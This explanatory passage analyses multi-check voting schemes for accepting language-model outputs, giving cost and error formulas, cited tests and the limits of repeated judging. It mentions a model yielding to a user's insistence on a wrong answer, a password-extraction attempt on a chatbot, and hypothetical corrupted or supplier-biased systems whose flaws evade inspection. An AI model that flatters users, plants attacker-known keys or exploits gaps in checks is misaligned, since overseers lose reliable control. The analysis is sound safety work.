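### Several checks and a threshold

If one check is too unreliable, a system can run n checks on each output and accept it only if at least k approve. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, analyse a system that generates a new output whenever there are too few approvals. Suppose each check approves a correct output with probability g and a wrong one with probability h, independently of the other checks. A correct output then passes with probability

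G = the sum of C(n, i) × gⁱ × (1−g)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n,

and a wrong one with probability H, which is the same sum with h in place of g. G and H replace t and a in the formula for accuracy after acceptance. If generating an output costs 1 and each check costs c, the average cost of an accepted output is

(1 + nc) / (pG + (1−p)H).

The operator estimates p, g, h and c from a sample, calculates the error rate and cost for many combinations of n and k, and picks the cheapest one that meets the target.

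In one of Watts and Sokol's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a user then insisted on a particular wrong answer. The model ended up giving a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. Checks by the same model approved 72.9% of correct answers and 20.6% of wrong ones, and each cost 29% as much as generating an answer. The formulas then give:

| Checks (n) | Approvals required (k) | Accepted answers that are wrong | Cost per accepted answer |
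|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.6% | 14.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.7% | 12.0 |

Requiring more approvals reduces errors but also rejects more correct answers, which the system then has to replace. Requiring six approvals from nine checks therefore takes less computation overall than requiring five from six, with almost the same error rate.

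When Watts and Sokol ran the system with six checks, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. They report a threshold of four approvals, but their formula gives the error rate they predicted, 15.5%, only with a threshold of three. In a second test, a customer service chatbot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Checking reduced its failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. Each test used only one prompt, so neither shows how well the method works on other tasks.

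### What repeated checks can't fix

In the table, all wrong answers are equally easy to detect. If 2% of them were instead so convincing that each check approved them 90% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 0.7% to 4.6% with nine checks and six required approvals. Requiring all nine approvals would raise it further, to about 18%, because the convincing wrong answers pass more often than the correct ones.

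Watts and Sokol prove that an operator can make the error rate as low as they want if some safe output has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. When they allowed approval rates to differ between outputs in the mathematics test, each tenfold reduction in errors added 9.9 to the cost, compared with 3.8 under the simpler calculation. They extrapolate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take about 109 times the cost of an unchecked output. But a sample of 100 outputs or fewer could easily miss a convincing error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

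Iyengar measured this effect with the eight judges on MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. In general, if extra calls increase H by a larger factor than G, they lower the accuracy that many attempts can reach.

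On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Verifier (2026)* also reports that repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria each improve a model's judgements. Repetition removes random mistakes in judging, so a caller should test whether those are the main problem before paying for more calls. If the same wrong outputs keep passing, the caller needs a different kind of check, such as running the program or looking up the source.

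### Flaws that no inspection can find

Some flaws depend on facts outside the output. Suppose a caller asks for a random encryption key. A trustworthy system draws 128 random bits, while a corrupted one returns 128 bits that an attacker drew at random earlier and kept a copy of. The two systems could return the same key, but the key from the corrupted system would be useless because the attacker already knows it.

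A checker that sees only the key has to treat both cases alike, so t equals a. The formula then gives p for the accuracy after acceptance, the same as with no check. More checks or a more capable judge won't change this. The caller has to control how the key is made, for example by generating it on a trusted device. Where that isn't possible, a method such as consensus sampling uses information from outside the output, namely how likely other models were to produce it.

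Other outputs depend on facts that the checker can't see. A report that a valve is closed reads the same whether the valve is open or closed, so someone has to look at the valve or read an independent sensor. A flaw may also be visible only across many outputs. If a purchasing assistant always favours one supplier when two offers are equally good, each recommendation is defensible by itself, but a record of many decisions can show the bias.
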